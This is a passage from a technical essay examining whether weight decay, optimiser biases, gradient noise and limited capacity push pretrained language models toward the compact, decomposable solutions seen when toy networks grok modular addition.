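where β₁ controls how long AdamW remembers past gradients and is usually 0.9. With the peak learning rate of the GPT-2 run and λ = 0.1, a typical weight would settle at about 0.055, and each weight vector would turn by about 0.14 degrees per step.

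Neither formula includes the data or the loss, so two scale-invariant networks with the same settings should reach similar norms even if one learns a rule and the other is trained on nonsense. Kosson and colleagues derived the formulas for a random walk and do not claim they capture every detail of training, but they found that the predictions hold well in various real networks.

The image experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Some of their classifiers ended with the same parameter norm and training loss but different test errors, because they had trained at different learning rates earlier. The standard account treats weight decay as adding the squared norm to the training loss, but that sum would be the same for these networks.

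Real transformers are only partly scale-invariant, so the norm of their weights still has some effect on what they compute. Each block adds its output to a running vector that has not been normalised, so larger weights at the end of a block can give that block more influence. The embedding and output layers also depend on scale. Normalisation layers often have trainable multipliers, called gains, which can compensate when decay shrinks the weights. A language model's total norm therefore combines weights whose size matters, weights whose size does not, and weights whose size other parameters can offset.

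### Later tests with models of up to a billion parameters

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest confirmation of the GPT-2 result in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on three text collections with three optimisers. Each comparison paired two runs with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm at every step. Across 26 comparisons, the median of the average difference in loss was 0.0025, and no comparison reached 0.005. By comparison, changing only the random starting weights of their 124-million-parameter model shifted the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the order of the data shifted it by 0.016.

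They also repeated the central test of D'Angelo and colleagues. They compared a run at λ = 0.1 with a run without decay whose learning rate was adjusted to match the first run's effective rate. The two runs' losses differed by 0.0048 on average. When the run without decay kept its original learning rate, its loss differed substantially from that of the run at λ = 0.1.

Scale invariance cannot fully explain this agreement. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed one kind of normalisation from the attention layers, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. They then also fixed the gains, which makes a network more scale-invariant and should have improved the match if scale invariance were the whole cause, but the difference rose to 0.0184. They leave the mechanism open, so the rule is empirical, established for models up to a thousand times smaller than the largest in use.

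Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, which studies how to carry learning rates from small models to large ones. They argue that weight decay acts mainly as a second learning-rate setting. At equilibrium, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), so raising either the learning rate η or the weight decay λ increases it. Without decay, scale-invariant weights keep growing and the relative updates keep shrinking, which may partly explain why models trained without decay do worse.

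*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from weight decay in ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 96 billion tokens in one pass. The models converged faster without it. This conflicts with the claim that decay generally improves pretraining, but it fits the view that decay changes the effective learning rate, since a higher rate may help or hurt depending on how well the developer chose the original one.

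Two models with matching loss curves can still differ in how they store what they know. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models pretrained with stronger decay gained more from later fine-tuning, and that some of them overtook models that had been better after pretraining. Decay evidently changes models in ways that the pretraining loss does not measure. But the matching experiments do show that a lower loss with weight decay is not evidence that decay has found a simpler solution, which removes one argument for simplicity pressure.

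### How strongly developers set weight decay

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes λ = 0.1 as standard practice for language models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists the settings of three recent open models, all of which use this value. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their active parameter count is a better guide to their working size than their total.

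| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Peak learning rate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 22 trillion | about 700 | 0.00025 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 480 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | about 650 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

According to Apte, the developers of all three models trained most weight matrices with Muon, an optimiser that has been replacing AdamW since 2025, and used AdamW for other parts, such as the embeddings. Muon makes each update to a matrix about equally strong in every direction the matrix can act on. It shrinks the weights by the same factor as AdamW, 1 − ηλ. In each model the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak, which also cut the decay per step to a tenth.

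Developers of closed frontier models generally do not publish training settings such as weight decay. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues had to rely on hints when they discussed how these companies choose learning rates, such as a configuration file for Grok-2 and a citation in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Any claim about weight decay in the most capable models therefore rests on the assumption that their developers follow roughly the same recipe as developers of open models.

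### Whether decay has time to act

A λ of 0.1 is a tenth of the value in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition run, and the learning rates in the table are four or five times lower, so each step of pretraining shrinks the weights 40 to 50 times less. But language models can train for many more steps, and condition 4 concerns the total shrinkage over training.

Wang and Aitchison show that AdamW's weights are a running average of past updates, in which an update made k steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−kηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. After 1/(ηλ) steps, an update's share has dropped to 37% of its original size. Multiplying ηλ by the number of training steps gives the number of such periods in a whole run, which is a useful measure of how strong the weight decay is. An early contribution that later training never renews falls to 5% of its original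 size if this product is 3, and to less than 0.005% if it is 10.

In the modular-addition run, each epoch was a single step, so the product was 0.001 × 1 × 40,000 = 40. The network generalised when the product reached about 10 and finished its cleanup at about 14.

In the GPT-2 runs of D'Angelo and colleagues, the product was 0.0006 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 3 with λ = 0.1, and 9 with λ = 0.3. Both values are below the one at which the toy network generalised, and they are also low by the standards of current models. The largest model that Apte trained had 932 million parameters, about 310 million of them active, and its product was 0.0048 × 0.1 × 376,000, or about 180.

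For the three large models in the table, the product also depends on the batch size in tokens, because larger batches mean fewer steps. Apte's compilation does not include batch sizes. If each step used 4 million tokens, the products would range from about 78 for Kimi K2 to 160 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 64 million, the range would be about 5 to 10. The product would equal the toy value of 40 at batch sizes of roughly 8 million tokens for Kimi K2, 14 million for GLM-4.5 and 16 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

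These figures all use the peak learning rate, so they overstate the total decay for language models. If the rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, its average is about 55% of the peak, which cuts the total by nearly half. Even so, many pretraining runs probably contain as much decay, relative to their length, as the part of the toy run in which the network grokked. The value of λ alone therefore does not show that weight decay in language models is too weak to matter.

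Bergsma and colleagues asked how much decay gives the lowest loss. They trained hundreds of GPT-2-style models with AdamW, some with as many as 3.3 billion parameters, and varied λ, batch size, model size and the amount of text. They express their results as the AdamW timescale, the fraction of training over which past updates persist:

τ = B/(ηλD)

where B is the batch size and D the total number of training tokens. Since D/B is the number of steps, τ is one divided by the product calculated above.

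The best τ fell steadily as the number of tokens per parameter rose. Bergsma and colleagues put it at around 1.0 for 1 token per parameter and 0.01 for 1,000. At a τ of 1.0 the final weights average over the whole run, and at 0.01 they average over roughly the last hundredth of it. Both figures are rough, because the exponent of the fitted curve, about −0.52, gives a τ closer to 0.03 at 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the value at 1 is extrapolated from models trained on 20 to 1,280.

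For models with 480 to 700 tokens per parameter, like those in the table, the best product would then be between 25 and 80, depending on whether one uses the exponent or the rounded figures. The toy run's 40 is within this range. The comparison is loose because Bergsma and colleagues fitted their law to models that were trained with AdamW, not Muon, and that use all their parameters for every token.

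The law also contradicts an earlier recommendation. In experiments that repeated the data several times, Wang and Aitchison found the best timescale covered a roughly constant number of epochs, which means λ should fall as the dataset grows. In one-pass training, Bergsma and colleagues found that longer runs should average over a smaller share of the data. Keeping λ at 0.1 for runs of every length will sometimes put it far from the best value, but this raises the loss only slightly. For a model with 111 million parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter, tuning λ lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805.

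A model can retain what it learned early in training even when the timescale is short. Bergsma and colleagues point out that treating the weights as an average ignores how each update depends on the earlier weights. When decay weakens something useful, the loss rises slightly and later updates build it up again, so only what does not help predict later text fades. In this respect pretraining resembles the toy account, in which decay removes whatever the data no longer support.

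### A loss gradient that does not vanish

The two settings differ more on condition 3. The toy network's training loss gets close to zero, where weight decay can influence which solution the network learns, but a language model's never does. Apte's largest model, trained with ordinary decay, finished with a validation loss of 2.675, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 7% (as a geometric average). Much of the remaining error would persist however long the model trained, because people do not write predictably.

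Every batch therefore produces a substantial gradient. The gradient averaged over all possible text may become small late in training, but the optimiser processes only one batch at a time, and each batch contains different text that the model fails to predict. AdamW rescales gradients, so even those that are mostly noise move the weights at a normal speed.

The formulas of Kosson and colleagues imply that, with the peak learning rate of the GPT-2 run and λ = 0.1, the gradient step at equilibrium is about 40 times as large as the decay step. The bound in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* requires the gradient step to be smaller than the decay step.

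This comparison of single steps makes decay look weaker than it is. Noisy gradient steps point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas decay always points towards zero. Over 1/(ηλ) steps the two have effects of similar size, which is why they can balance. After decay shrinks the weights in the toy network, little except the general circuit grows back, but in a language model new gradients keep changing the weights until the last step, and some of those changes are noise.

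Condition 3 fits pretraining poorly for a second reason. In the efficiency account, norm decides between the memorising solution and the general solution only because both reach the same training loss. In one-pass pretraining, a solution that only stores old answers does badly on new text, so the training loss itself favours the general solution and weight decay isn't needed to decide between them.

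Ties could still occur between two circuits that work equally well on new text. Suppose a model could compute the same thing with a simple, small-norm circuit or a roundabout, larger-norm one. Switching between them would not change the loss, so the gradient would not oppose the switch, and weight decay could slowly move the model toward the smaller-norm circuit, as it does in modular addition. Condition 3 would hold for that pair of circuits even though it fails for the model as a whole. The experiments that match loss curves can't rule this out, because the switch would not affect the loss. Researchers would have to compare the weights or circuits of models trained with and without decay at the same effective learning rate to detect it.

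### Weaker decay towards the end of training

Apte found that weakening weight decay towards the end of training helps language models. If decay cleaned them up late in training, as it does the modular-addition network, weakening it then should hurt.

Apte replaced the standard shrinking factor, 1 − ηλ, with 1 − ηλ · (η/η_max), where η_max is the peak learning rate. The two rules are the same at the peak, but by the end of training, when the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, the new rule gives a tenth of the decay that the standard rule would. Defazio had proposed the same rule in 2025 for other reasons, and Apte reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its large model Inkling with a similar one.

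Apte compared the rules on four mixture-of-experts models with 73 to 932 million parameters, trained with Muon on 610 to 650 tokens per active parameter. The new rule gave a lower validation loss at every size. With it, the smallest model reached the standard rule's best loss in 22% fewer steps, the two middle models in about 27% fewer, and the largest in 29% fewer. The largest model's best loss was 2.630 with the new rule and 2.675 with the standard one.

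Under standard decay, the typical size of the weights fell by about 60% from its peak, while under the new rule it stayed nearly constant. By the end, the model that predicted better had weights more than five times as large as the other model's.

Apte's explanation is that constant decay keeps pulling the weights away from the point where the loss is lowest, and he proves that this pull can be permanent in simple examples. The gain may also come from a lower effective learning rate. Larger weights turn more slowly for the same η, so the new rule lowers the effective rate at the end of training, when a lower rate reduces noise. A run with standard decay and the same effective rate would show how much of the gain comes from the effective rate alone.

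The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Apte used λ = 0.1 for both rules and did not tune it for each. In his largest run, the product of η, λ and the number of steps was about 180, several times the range that Bergsma and colleagues' results would suggest for that many tokens per parameter. The standard model may have had too much decay, in which case a smaller constant λ might have recovered part of the difference.

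## Simplicity preferences that come from the optimiser itself

In pretraining, weight decay affects the loss mostly by changing the effective learning rate. Training could still favour simple networks through implicit regularisation. Whether this could have the same effect as weight decay in toy networks depends on which quantity the optimiser makes small, and when during training it does so.

The stage of training matters because "simplicity bias" has two meanings. A network may learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so its complexity grows throughout training. Or it may first fit the data with a complicated solution and later simplify it, so its complexity rises and then falls. Only this late fall in complexity resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition.

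### Learning simple patterns first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, looked for the first kind of bias in Pythia, a family of open language models that range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were saved repeatedly throughout training. They generated artificial text using the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training text. In one version, they drew each token independently according to its frequency. In another, each token depended only on the one before it. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone does as well as possible on the first version, while a model that relies on grammar does worse because that text has none.

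The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs, and then rose until about step 1,000, by which time the models relied on longer patterns. The loss later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, meaning that the largest model had begun to pick up the statistics of an artificial passage from the passage itself. They saw no such rise on text generated from runs of three or four tokens, so the evidence that models move beyond simple statistics covers only single tokens and pairs.

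To explain the order, Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a sum over statistics of the data:

expected loss = Σₖ (k-th derivatives of the loss at the average input / k!) × (k-th-order statistics)

First-order statistics are averages, second-order ones describe how two inputs vary together, and so on. For text, they correspond to the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations. In a new network, dividing by k! makes the later terms tiny, so using the early ones lowers the loss most. Once the network has learned those, the later terms offer the best way to lower the loss further. The argument is informal, since it assumes that the derivatives of an untrained network behave well, but it predicts that complexity grows during training and includes no mechanism that would later reduce it.

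*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), which introduced this "distributional" simplicity bias, describes theories in which complexity grows only as much as needed to fit the data. This limit constrains a language model only weakly, because the model never finishes fitting its data.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in 1,418 saved models, including two architectures other than the transformer. The models' predictions followed single-word frequencies most closely at first, then the frequencies of pairs, and so on up to sequences of five words. When the influence of single-word frequency peaked, a formula using three measures explained 86–98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: the word's frequency,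 its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. That share then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, though it stayed above half. A short description therefore captures less of a model's behaviour as training continues.

The early mechanisms also seem to survive. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Chang and Bergen, who found circuits in the Pythia models that predict a token from the previous one. These circuits persist throughout training, although they become less effective and less distinct. In modular addition, by contrast, cleanup removes the earlier solution.

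Simple-first learning thus predicts that language models are most compact early in training. It offers more hope for decomposability, because if a network adds mechanisms one at a time, researchers might be able to isolate each by comparing checkpoints. But the blurring of the pair-prediction circuits suggests that these mechanisms may not stay separate.

### How far the order depends on the optimiser

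The order may come from the data instead. *Position*, a 2026 paper arguing that a science of AI must study training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. A common word appears in training data far more often than any particular five-word phrase. Michaelov and colleagues likewise suspect that predicting the next word shapes these phases more than the details of the model do.

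In small networks, though, the optimiser clearly matters. Plain gradient descent on a two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first. A pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to appear, and each one adds 1 to the rank of the solution. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) contrasts this with a simplified version of Muon, which learns all the patterns at the same speed because its updates are equally strong in every direction.

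They then showed that this can change what a network learns. In one task, the same four numbers appeared in seven input formats, and the network had to translate each number into a fixed vector through one of seven output channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the gradient from small batches) and with simplified Muon both fitted these combinations perfectly. The SGD network also got the other 35 right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The simplified-Muon network got the unseen combinations wrong, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank. Similarly, a small transformer that learned to count around a circle in steps of various sizes extended the pattern to a step size missing from training when trained with SGD, but not with the full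 Muon optimiser.

Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, but they cite a finding that GPT-2 memorises more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. If their results hold for large models, the move to Muon in recent language models has weakened one source of simplicity pressure. Training large language models with SGD is still too unstable to allow a direct comparison at scale.

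Adam also appears to weaken the preference for simple solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent by training two-layer networks on artificial data made of several clusters. Gradient descent separated the classes with a straight line, whereas Adam found a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. The curved boundary was also more accurate on new data, so a preference for simple solutions does not always help generalisation.

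These results concern the order in which networks learn. They don't rule out a later cleanup, since Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition network with AdamW and it still ended with a clean circuit.

### The norm that each optimiser limits

The squared norm is the natural measure of size for plain gradient descent, but not for the optimisers that train language models. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that AdamW with weight decay limits the size of the largest weight. An Adam step moves each weight by at most about η on average, while decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|, so a weight stops growing when |w| reaches 1/λ.

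They prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the loss among networks with no weight above 1/λ in absolute value. They assume that every step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate never rises and that its sum over all steps is infinite. They also assume β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ controls how long past gradients affect the updates and β₂ does the same for past squared gradients.

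Xie and Li tested the limit on a two-layer transformer trained on a small text collection, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. For three choices of β₁ and β₂, the largest weight settled below about 1 when λ = 1 and below about 0.5 when λ = 2, as predicted. It did not with the default values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. With those defaults, the bound requires ηλ to be far below 1 − β₂ = 0.001, and ηλ was larger than that in this experiment. Pretraining usually meets this requirement. In the GPT-2 run of D'Angelo and colleagues, for example, ηλ was at most 0.00006.

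But the limit is too loose to constrain the weights much in pretraining. At λ = 0.1 it is 10, about 180 times the typical weight of 0.055 that Kosson and colleagues' formula gives for the GPT-2 run. Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are noisy, because the average update is then much smaller than η.

For Muon, Apte proves a matching result about singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon's update has no singular value above 1, so with constant weight decay λ, no singular value of the weights can stay above 1/λ in the long run. He states the result for a simple quadratic loss, but the bound follows from the size of the updates alone. His version of Muon multiplies the update for an m × n matrix by 0.2√max(m, n) without changing the decay. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with λ = 0.1, this raises the limit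 from 10 to 64.

Neither limit alone favours sparse or low-rank weights, as four small matrices show. In these examples, λ = 1, so both limits are 1, and a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

| Matrix | Non-zero entries | Rank | Squared norm | Largest entry | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry: [1 0; 0 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity: [1 0; 0 1] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
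| Mixed: [0.71 0.71; 0.71 −0.71] | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| All ones: [1 1; 1 1] | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The mixed matrix satisfies both limits even though it has full rank and no zeros. Muon's limit excludes the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1. If the model's task requires a stronger response than Muon's limit allows in a single direction, the matrix has to use several directions, which raises its rank.

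The identity and the mixed matrix differ in decomposability, since the identity keeps its two inputs separate and the mixed matrix blends them. Their singular values are the same, so Muon's limit does not distinguish them. The mixed matrix's largest entry is smaller than the identity's, so AdamW's limit, where it has any effect, is less restrictive for the mixed matrix.

Similar preferences can exist without weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, relative to the size of the weights. For a class of smooth networks and a falling learning rate, the paper proves that Adam tends to maximise the margin relative to the largest weight, and Muon relative to a norm built from the largest singular values. These results have little bearing on pretraining,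 because a positive margin requires the network to get every training example right, and language models do not.

### Whether Adam prefers simple solutions at all

One argument from online discussions of grokking is that Adam's preference is barely a simplicity preference. Gradient descent favours solutions it can reach with a small total movement of the weights, while Adam mainly limits how far any one weight moves. In ten dimensions, the region in which no weight moves by more than 1 has about 400 times the volume of the region in which the total movement is at most 1. This ratio grows rapidly with the number of weights, so Adam seems to rule out far fewer networks than gradient descent does.

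However, volume is a poor measure of simplicity, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and comparing the two regions at the same radius is an arbitrary choice. A linear model with 101 weights is a better example. It has 100 training examples, each with the target 1. Its output on example i is wᵢ + r, where wᵢ is used only for that example and r is shared by all of them. The model can fit the data by setting every wᵢ to 1, which memorises it, or by setting r to 1, which captures the rule because the output on a new example is just r.

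Starting from zero, the gradient for r is 100 times the gradient for each wᵢ, because all the examples contribute to it. Gradient descent therefore ends with r = 0.99 and wᵢ = 0.01, close to the rule. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so every weight moves equally and ends at 0.5. Weight decay doesn't then move the weights toward the rule, because it shrinks them all equally and Adam restores them equally. The original argument included the claim that decay would move AdamW to the rule and so produce grokking, but its author withdrew that claim for this reason.

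The largest weight is 1 for pure memorisation and for the pure rule, but 0.5 for an equal mixture of the two. In this model, pressure to reduce the largest weight therefore favours keeping half of the memorised solution.

Small batches partly restore the preference for the rule. If each batch holds 10 of the 100 examples, the gradient for a given wᵢ is non-zero in only one step out of ten. Its average is a tenth of its non-zero value, but its root-mean-square size is 1/√10 of that value, so Adam moves wᵢ at about 0.32 times the speed of r. The model ends near r = 0.76. With one example per batch, the same rough calculation gives 0.91. A mechanism that helps predict many passages of text would have a similar advantage over one that helps with a single passage. But this advantage acts from the first step, so it would reduce memorisation throughout training and would not produce a late cleanup.

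The forum argument is right that Adam lacks gradient descent's built-in preference for the rule in the linear model, but this doesn't show that AdamW never simplifies deeper networks. Nanda and colleagues used every training pair at each step, so there was no batch noise, but AdamW still removed the memorised answers.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Noise could also simplify a network that has already fitted the data, which would make noise the closest substitute for weight decay in the toy account. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which the noise from small batches pushes networks out of sharp minima and into flatter ones.

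A preference for flatter solutions could act like weight decay, as in a model with two weights, u and v, and the loss (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give uv = 1, so both fit perfectly. The sharpness at any such solution, measured by the largest curvature of the loss, is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Because this is twice the squared norm of the weights, moving towards flatter solutions in this model also lowers the norm.

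The example also shows that flatter need not mean simpler, because its two settings compute the same function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that researchers should interpret sharpness relative to the function a network has learned. Researchers also disagree about whether SGD tends to find flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) points out that a change in sharpness during training is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on where training started.

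If noise does favour flatness, it should lead to solutions that are compact in a limited sense. A flat solution tolerates rounding, so each weight can be described with fewer digits. The solution may still use many weights, and redundant copies of a mechanism could make a network flatter by averaging out errors. It is unclear whether flatter solutions would also be more decomposable.

The benefit of the gradient noise from small batches depends on whether the data repeat. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained two image classifiers and a small GPT-2 model with different batch sizes. When the data repeated, small batches often ended with a lower test loss, even though large batches improved faster at first. In single-pass training, which was approximated for one of the image datasets, large batches gave a lower loss at every step. The GPT-2 model showed both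 patterns, so the difference comes from repetition and not from the use of images.

Vyas and colleagues also switched some one-pass runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss quickly dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a delay. Output comparisons also suggested that the switched and large-batch models had learned similar functions once the noise was equal. Noise seems to have made these models fluctuate around the same training path without leading them to a different solution. However, the comparison covered loss and outputs but not weights, so noise may still change how compactly a model stores the same function.

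Noise affects flatness in language models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters with AdamW on 50 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. Sharpness fell steeply early in training. Later, batches of about 0.5 million tokens gave wider minima than batches of 7.8 million, but their theory predicts that the larger batches reach a lower loss. They therefore recommend starting with small batches and increasing the size late in training.

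In their theory, the noise strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Because the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, the pressure towards flat minima should be weakest when a grokking-style cleanup would need it.

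## Whether pretraining data leave a memorised solution to replace

In the toy experiments, training simplified a network that had already memorised its training set. Conditions 1 and 2 describe this starting point, where a memorising solution fits the data first and a general solution can reach the same loss with a lower parameter norm. A language model trained on each passage once has no fixed set of examples to fit first and generalise from later, and memorising a passage lowers its training loss only if the passage appears again. Condition 1 therefore fails for the corpus as a whole, and grokking in its original sense does not apply.

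However, many passages in a corpus are related. Software licences and famous quotations appear thousands of times, the same facts recur in different words, and simple sums occur in recipes, invoices and homework. Each of these could act as a small training set within a run that makes only one pass over the corpus. This is why Li and colleagues measure memorisation passage by passage in their study of the open model OLMoE.

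### Small datasets inside a large corpus

Duplicated passages easily meet condition 1, because a model can memorise them and lower its loss each time they recur. But they fail condition 2, because no rule generates text such as a software licence, so there is no general solution for weight decay to favour. The same is true of most rare facts, such as a person's date of birth. Memorising is the right solution for this material, and it remains the simplest one however long training lasts.

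Narrow skills such as addition are more promising, because they have a rule that could replace memorised answers. A model reads more distinct sums as training proceeds, so addition could start below its critical dataset size and cross it midway. The model might memorise the first few hundred sums and later switch to a procedure. The switch would barely change the overall loss, since sums make up a tiny share of the text.

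For pretraining to leave a memorised solution to replace, the same sums have to recur. If total weight decay is the same as in the modular-addition run, the AdamW timescale is a fortieth of training, so a particular sum would have to appear about 40 times, evenly spread, for the model to renew its stored answer once per timescale.

The sums that recur this often are mostly small ones like 2 + 2, and there are too few of them for memorising to take much of the model's capacity. Sums of large numbers are plentiful but almost never recur, so the model cannot memorise them, and learning the rule directly lowers the training loss. Grokking within a single skill needs many distinct examples that each recur often. The word endings of a language with little text online might meet this condition. This is only a rough argument from timescales. One could test it by counting how often each example of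 a skill occurs in the training text and following that skill across checkpoints.

### Critical dataset size in text classifiers

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find a critical dataset size outside arithmetic. Varma and colleagues defined this size by parameter norm, but Zhu, Fu and colleagues defined it by performance, as the smallest number of examples at which a model both fits its training set and reaches its final test accuracy. They expected a model to memorise without generalising when it has far fewer examples than this, to generalise late when it has about this many, and to memorise and generalise at the same time when it has far more.

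Modular addition followed this pattern. Near the threshold, a one-layer transformer memorised its examples within 500 steps and needed about 3,500 to generalise. With more data, it generalised after about 500 steps.

Real text required an altered set-up. Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. They multiplied the initial weights by ten, set λ to 0.01 and switched off dropout, a form of regularisation that disables random parts of the network during training. On IMDB, training accuracy soon approached 100% while test accuracy stayed at the chance level of 50%. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%. On Yelp, they had to discard 90% of the reviews to make test accuracy lag behind training accuracy, because the two rose together on the full set. Discarding the reviews lowered accuracy by only about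 5%.

The threshold was also less sharp than in arithmetic. IMDB models with too little data still reached about 67% accuracy, compared with about 80% for those with enough. Beyond the threshold, the time to generalise stayed near 400,000 steps as data increased, whereas in modular addition it had shrunk.

These networks classified reviews and saw each one many times, so they are weak evidence about models trained to predict text in one pass over the data. Their enlarged initial weights are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues would say that these weights made training lazy, in which case the delay came from an unusual starting point rather than competition between two solutions. The experiments do show that researchers can deliberately produce delayed generalisation on natural text.

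Zhu and colleagues conjecture that large language models also grok, but too quickly for anyone to notice, because the models have abundant data and many kinds of regularisation. Loss curves cannot test this conjecture, because they would show no visible delay either if it were true or if pretraining had no memorising phase at all.

### When a model runs out of room

Like weight decay, limited capacity can discourage memorisation, because a network has a fixed number of parameters and each can store only so much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?*. They divide the information a model holds about its data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, and "unintended memorization", which is information about the particular dataset. Random data contain nothing to generalise from, so whatever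 a model retains of them is memorisation. As the random datasets grew, the amount that GPT-family models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, the models memorised more until they reached capacity. On still larger datasets, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. The paper calls this "grokking", but in a different sense from the one used here, because the change appears between models trained on different amounts of text and does not require any single model to generalise late in its training.

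The 3.6-bit figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to very small transformers trained on random labels and estimated 0.78 bits per parameter. It describes its measurements as the amounts the networks stored, which may be less than they could have stored.

Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model could not memorise a pretraining corpus. Apte's largest model finished with a loss of 2.675, which is about 3.9 bits per token that it could not predict and would have had to store. A model therefore has room for the unpredictable part of roughly 0.9 tokens per parameter. With the 20 tokens per parameter that researchers often call compute-optimal, it could store about 5% of what it cannot predict, and with 500 tokens per parameter, about 0.2%.

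The toy networks, by contrast, had enough capacity to memorise their training data. In Power and colleagues' division run, there were 4,656 training examples, each with one of 97 possible answers. Storing each answer takes about 6.6 bits, so storing them all takes about 31,000 bits. The network had about 400,000 parameters, and even at 0.78 bits per parameter it could have stored ten times that much. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why it generalised.

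In pretraining, limited capacity could favour general solutions even without weight decay. Once a model is full, it can store another passage only by losing something else. A rule that covers many passages frees space, which the model can use to lower its loss elsewhere. This pressure comes from the training loss and can act early in a run, so it would not produce a late cleanup. It makes each mechanism use less capacity but does not simplify the whole network, because the model fills the freed space again.

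### How a shortage of room can blur circuits

Limited capacity may also make a model harder to separate into its component parts. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to represent. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

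| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's entries and adds the results. When only A is present, the checks for A, B and C give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When A and B are present together, the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B are each detected at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things that text can be about.

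The network now uses one fewer neuron, so it is more compact. But it is less decomposable, because neuron 1 now responds to all three features and switching it off disturbs all of them. Capacity pressure could therefore work against condition 5, the claim that people can also understand a simpler solution part by part. The modular-addition network had 512 neurons for only five frequencies, so it had little need to share neurons. This spare capacity may be one reason its circuit is so readable.

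This objection is limited because the three features still have their own directions, so a researcher who looks for directions instead of single neurons may be able to find them. But the features still interfere, so none can be tested in complete isolation from the others. The example also shows only that crowding can cause sharing, not how much of the sharing in real language models it causes.

### The same number of tokens, fresh or repeated

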